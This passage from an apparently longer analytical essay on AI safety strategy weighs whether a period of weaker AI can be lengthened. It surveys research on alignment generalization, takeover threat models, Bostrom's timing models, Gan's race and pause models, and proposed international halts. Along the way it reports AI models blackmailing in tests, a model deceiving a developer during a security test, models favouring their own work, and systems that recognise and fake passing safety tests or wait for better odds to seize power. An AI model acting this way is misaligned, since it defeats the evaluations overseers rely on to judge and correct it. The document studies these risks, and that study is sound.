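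Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues fit this view, because they had to try many sets of examples to find the ones that worked. In the advice set, Claude rewrote each answer to bring it closer to the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Some alignment training does generalize widely, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training will.

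None of these results tests whether methods that work on weaker systems also work on systems able to take over, which is what Yudkowsky and Shlegeris were arguing about. The training and test situations differed greatly, but each comparison used a model of roughly the same ability, and in none of the situations could the model have taken over anything. A method that carries over from giving advice to handling e-mail could still fail when a far more able system sees a real chance to seize power. Kutasov and colleagues say that failures like blackmail are not catastrophic at present levels of ability, and that it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working.

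Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. This is the closest thing to a test across levels of ability, but it is not a systematic study of how the effect changes with ability. The later models presumably include Mythos 5, which deceived a real software developer during a security test, so good results on blackmail did not prevent a different fault in a stronger model.

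Six months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who also contributed to the Anthropic paper, had called most current language models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human. But he was still very worried about future systems.

A closer test would offer an AI what it believes is a real chance to take over. The participant who imagined the two-mode satellite doubted that anyone could build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that researchers can run such tests on weaker AI and improve their methods there. That is true, but it doesn't test whether the methods would work on a superintelligence. Researchers may also be able to learn from AIs that try to take over with only a 1% chance of success. But those would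 be the reckless AIs, and training away their behavior would leave the AIs that wait for better odds.

Shlegeris suggested extrapolating a short distance at a time. If a method against cheating had worked on every model up to the point where AI could replace AI researchers, he thought it would very likely work for one more tenfold increase in effective compute, provided the researchers were thoughtful. They could prepare by making the training signal easier to fool, so that current models could cheat their supervisors as easily as future models might. He added that real companies would probably be far more reckless than this.

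### What a few years with near-human systems are worth

Lessons from weak systems might only have to hold for AI about as capable as people, rather than for superintelligence, if the human-level AI can then work out how to align its successors.

This is a large part of why Shlegeris thinks a three-year window with near-human systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. Researchers could study when serious misalignment appears and what reduces it. They could also use these systems for jobs they would not trust a superintelligence with, adding safeguards if necessary, because people can probably still control AI at that level. He still put the overall chance of an AI takeover at around 35%.

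Greenblatt estimated how much research a company could get from AIs that outdo the best human experts at AI and safety research, and that sincerely try to do good work even where people can't easily check it. He guessed that they might supply 3 million years of labour per year, equivalent to 60,000 copies each working at 50 times human speed. If a fifth of them worked on alignment, the company would get about eight years of research from a staff of 12,000 in two months, and about 25 years' worth in six months. Greenblatt stressed that the error bars are very wide. A shortage of computing power would limit experiments, though not purely theoretical work.

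He thought there was about a 60% chance that AI would not secretly work against people until some time after it outclassed the top experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance to the full scenario, in which there is also enough time and people succeed in handing the work over.

Greenblatt's opponent in this part of the discussion thought the calculation assumed its conclusion, because developers who can already build AI that is sincere and reliable on work nobody can check have solved much of the problem. Greenblatt agreed that this was where they differed. He thought AI at that level was about as likely as not to scheme by default. If it did not, he thought the rest of the problem might be fairly manageable, because researchers could test the systems repeatedly and learn from their failures.

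The plan replaces one difficult step with two. Developers must make near-human systems trustworthy enough to take over the research, and those systems must then make their successors safe. The first step is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly because people may survive some mistakes with human-level AI. But developers would have to judge research by systems that are better at it than they are, and a plausible but wrong answer about alignment might cause no harm until the successors were running. The models in Epoch's tests preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a problem in a system used to judge whether its successor is safe.

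The AI helpers Greenblatt has in mind are also no longer below human level by most measures. The benefit he describes comes at the very end of the sub-human phase or just after it, when the systems are most useful and least likely to be passively safe.

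## Whether the phase can be prolonged

A period of weaker AI can last because progress is hard or because people stop. If progress is hard, nobody has to agree to slow down, since a company that wants to go faster runs into the same obstacle as everyone else. If people stop, anyone who wants to can still take the next step, which usually gets cheaper over time. They have to keep deciding not to take it, and they need a way to know whether their rivals have decided the same.

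Erdil expects progress to be hard and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. The sixth premise is instead about stopping progress deliberately. It matters most if the forecasts of earlier dates are right, because a pause would then be the only source of extra time.

### What pushes towards an early end

Competition is the most obvious pressure to shorten the phase. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from the Automated Coder to AI that beats the top experts. A company that arrives earlier has better odds of leading the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's scenario, each company puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the race takes 18 months. A common limit on research, set to suit all three, would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe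 from 75% to 6%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common limit cuts it to about 4%.

AI companies put most of their computing power into research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its 2024 computing budget on research and development. At Anthropic, serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of spending on computing in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

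Growing computing power also works against a pause, because companies keep installing chips while they wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. On that scale, the research that takes 18 months at full speed amounts to 2^1.5 − 1 ≈ 1.83 units. Suppose a company pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes with the same share of its chips. It finishes in month *t*, where

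2^(*t*/12) = 2 + 1.83, so *t* ≈ 23.

A year's pause delays the end of the phase by only about five months, because the development itself takes 11 months instead of 18. People therefore have less time with each new level of ability.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. Researchers can look for them without large training runs, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. Nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so GLM 5.3 would still be able to build attacks on Firefox during any pause. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leaders, so a pause by the leaders alone would also give their followers time to catch up.

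### Bostrom's brief pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence, if they could choose. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People die of old age and disease during the wait, and a superintelligence with good aims might cure both.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

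(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting is a better option than never launching if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today, *s* the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best wait in years is

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

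or zero if the logarithm is negative. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The top row follows from the assumptions, although it looks perverse, because a year's wait would lower the risk by half a percentage point while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes. Long waits make sense only when research lowers the risk fast enough to justify waiting, but slowly enough that the work takes a long time. Bostrom also adds a preference for sooner benefits, a better quality of life after launch and an aversion to risk. These change the figures but don't usually produce very long delays.

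A more detailed version lets the speed of safety research change over time. Before AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have a system that is ready to deploy, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, because they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Progress remains fast for about another year, then returns to roughly its speed before AGI for several years as the easier problems run out. After that, it remains very slow indefinitely.

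Bostrom summarizes the advice from this model as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause is often a few months or a few years, long enough to collect the early gains. In many cases it is also best to reach AGI sooner, so that the productive period begins earlier.

Bostrom would hurry through the years of weaker systems and pause at the end of them, which is nearly the opposite of prolonging the sub-human phase. His pause depends on people being able to study a finished AGI without losing control of it. If such a system is no longer passively safe, the months in which researchers learn most are also dangerous, but his main model puts all the danger from AI at the launch.

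The advice also considers only people now alive and gives no weight to later generations, who would never exist if the launch went wrong. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if we count them, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Someone who counts them would be unlikely to accept the top row of the table. Bostrom himself says that the analysis does not amount to a policy.

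### Tests during the pause

Bostrom also considers a pause in which people don't know how dangerous their system is and test it to find out. He assumes its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system with risk *r* fails a test with probability *r*.

Suppose it passes one test before anyone has made it safer. The safer systems were more likely to pass, so they now count for more. The new average is the sum of *r*(1 − *r*) over the seven levels, divided by the sum of 1 − *r*:

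0.685 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 20%.

A failure would have raised the average to about 80%. In Bostrom's own schedule, the first test comes after safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a pass then lowers the average from 40% to about 24%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

All of this assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. Suppose there is an even chance, whatever the system's risk, that it can recognise tests and will always pass them. One pass then lowers the average risk only from 50% to about 40%. If every system can do this, the average stays at 50% however many tests a system passes. A pause spent on such tests would use up the time and make people more confident without good reason, so the case for a short pause depends on having evidence that a system can't fake.

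### What slowing buys

Bostrom's main model has a single dangerous moment, the launch. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, danger builds up throughout development. Part of it comes from running a model of a given ability and grows with every month at that level. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly danger = (danger of the current level + danger per advance × speed) × e^(−knowledge).

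A company that slows down makes the same advances and spends more months at each dangerous level, but it reaches each level with more safety knowledge. An extra month is worth taking if the knowledge it adds removes more future danger than the month creates. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, a month of research at the usual rate removes about 8% of all later danger, and pausing is nearly harmless, so a one-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 16 the same pause would do more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little later danger remains for the research to reduce.

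A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk much more. If the company moves its capability research into safety for that year and then develops at the original speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%.

Gan's model also tests Bostrom's reason for pausing late. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start moves only to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, and the later pause leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. A productivity increase larger than threefold could favour a later pause more strongly, and Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid progress. Gan and Bostrom also disagree less than it seems, because Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can already replace programmers, and neither model supports stopping a decade before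 AGI.

The result depends most on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. If people learn nothing from the research, slowing down makes matters worse. In one such example from Gan, a strict limit on capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models.

Accumulated computing power can help if the company doesn't use it to speed up development. After a year its computing power has quadrupled, so the company can follow the original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In Gan's example this leaves a risk of 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than he otherwise assumes. But customers get no service for 30 months, and the company has to resist using the spare chips to catch up.

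### Starting early to go slowly

Some people have argued against delay because they fear that chips would accumulate in the meantime. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written that year by two people outside OpenAI, is an attempt to make the strongest case for this view.

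Some people who favor an early takeoff accept that a late one would be safer if it were equally slow, but they argue that a late takeoff is less likely to be slow. Chips would accumulate while people waited, and somebody might then use them all at once. In 2023 there were also only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most willing to discuss the risks, so agreeing on a slower pace might have been easier than it would be later. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments have something definite to regulate.

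A reader of the essay suggested that, without a pause, people might give up six months now and gain three later. That trade is worth making if a later month is more than twice as useful. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case it would be well worth it.

The most serious objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. A company can build AGI sooner, but the technology may still improve quickly, and people will have lost the earlier years for nothing. One commenter compared the options using invented numbers. If takeoff is naturally fast and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers the odds of survival from 1% to 0%. If chips largely determine the speed of takeoff and alignment is only tricky, hurrying raises the odds from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the odds of survival are about 25% with hurrying and 3%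 without. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%.

Another objection is that governments could slow chip production too, since advanced chips depend on a few factories and a fragile supply chain. The argument also fits badly with what companies have done since. A company that moves early to avoid a stockpile of chips, and then buys chips as fast as it can, gives up much of the advantage it hoped for.

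### Restraint by companies

A leading company can pause for as long as it is ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and Byrnes likewise doubts that going slowly on purpose would gain more than months. In Gan's race, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common limit, the others reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a limit on all three would achieve.

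Many of the people building AI want a common limit to be possible. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances. That position is reasonable, since one company can achieve little alone, but it also suits a company that would prefer not to slow down first.

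On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. The Accord therefore gives companies no reason to prolong the phase, though audits could make what remains of it safer. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would also race harder, and the same safety effort under a common limit would leave a risk of only 4%.

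Companies can stop briefly when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did for eleven days that autumn after a research model gained limited internet access. A longer halt would be much more expensive, but some staff now think one may be necessary. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

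Keeping a model internal protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it does not stop AI from advancing. The company can still use the model to build a stronger one, and computing power that would have served customers becomes available for research. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how far AI had advanced, and might think the sub-human phase was continuing after it had ended inside a laboratory. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Slowing training would do more to lengthen the phase than withholding a release.

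### Pauses between rival countries

A government can make its own companies stop, but foreign ones may then catch up. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader six months ahead can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower catches up. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

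Both countries can pause longer if they stop together. In the model, a race gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, a joint 12-month pause 27%, and a joint 24-month pause 7%. The 7% figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both. If the other country's development remains dangerous, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79%.

A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. Each country's computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could advance faster the later it starts. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 after two. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If both countries commit to the same safety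 research and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement would hold at the baseline monitoring cost.

These dates follow from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. They do show why a promise to stop training isn't enough. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, three times as long as Gan's main example allows. A pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips, or much larger gains from cooperation.

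Actual talks are at a much earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control.

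Neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres, so the talks cannot yet prolong the phase, though an incident channel could shorten the time a country needs to respond. Fist and colleagues, in their report for the Institute for Progress, recommend using the talks to prepare methods of verification. That seems sensible, because neither side could rely on a pause it could not check.

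### A halt before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter approach. They think nobody is on track to solve alignment in time. Their agreement would stop AI from advancing before it can automate AI research and hold it there, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

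They argue that a partial halt would gain little. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition, attract other states with security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and pressure those that refused.

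The agreement would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ to train, so the ban would cover models well below the present frontier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI. Coalition members would track chips from the factory onwards, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

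A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the same computation achieves three times as much each year, then in four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The proposal therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues accept that under their plan people would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and there would be some openings for authoritarian control. Bostrom also worries about authoritarian control, and fears that a temporary ban could become permanent.

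This agreement could prolong the phase more than any of the other options, if dangerous AI continues to require large data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that it also has the least political support. It would be much less effective against the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. His estimate implies that training a system as efficient as a person would take about 2 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s, each doing about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do this in about a month without coming under the rules for monitored facilities. Against such AI, the agreement would depend mainly on its ban on research, which is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres.
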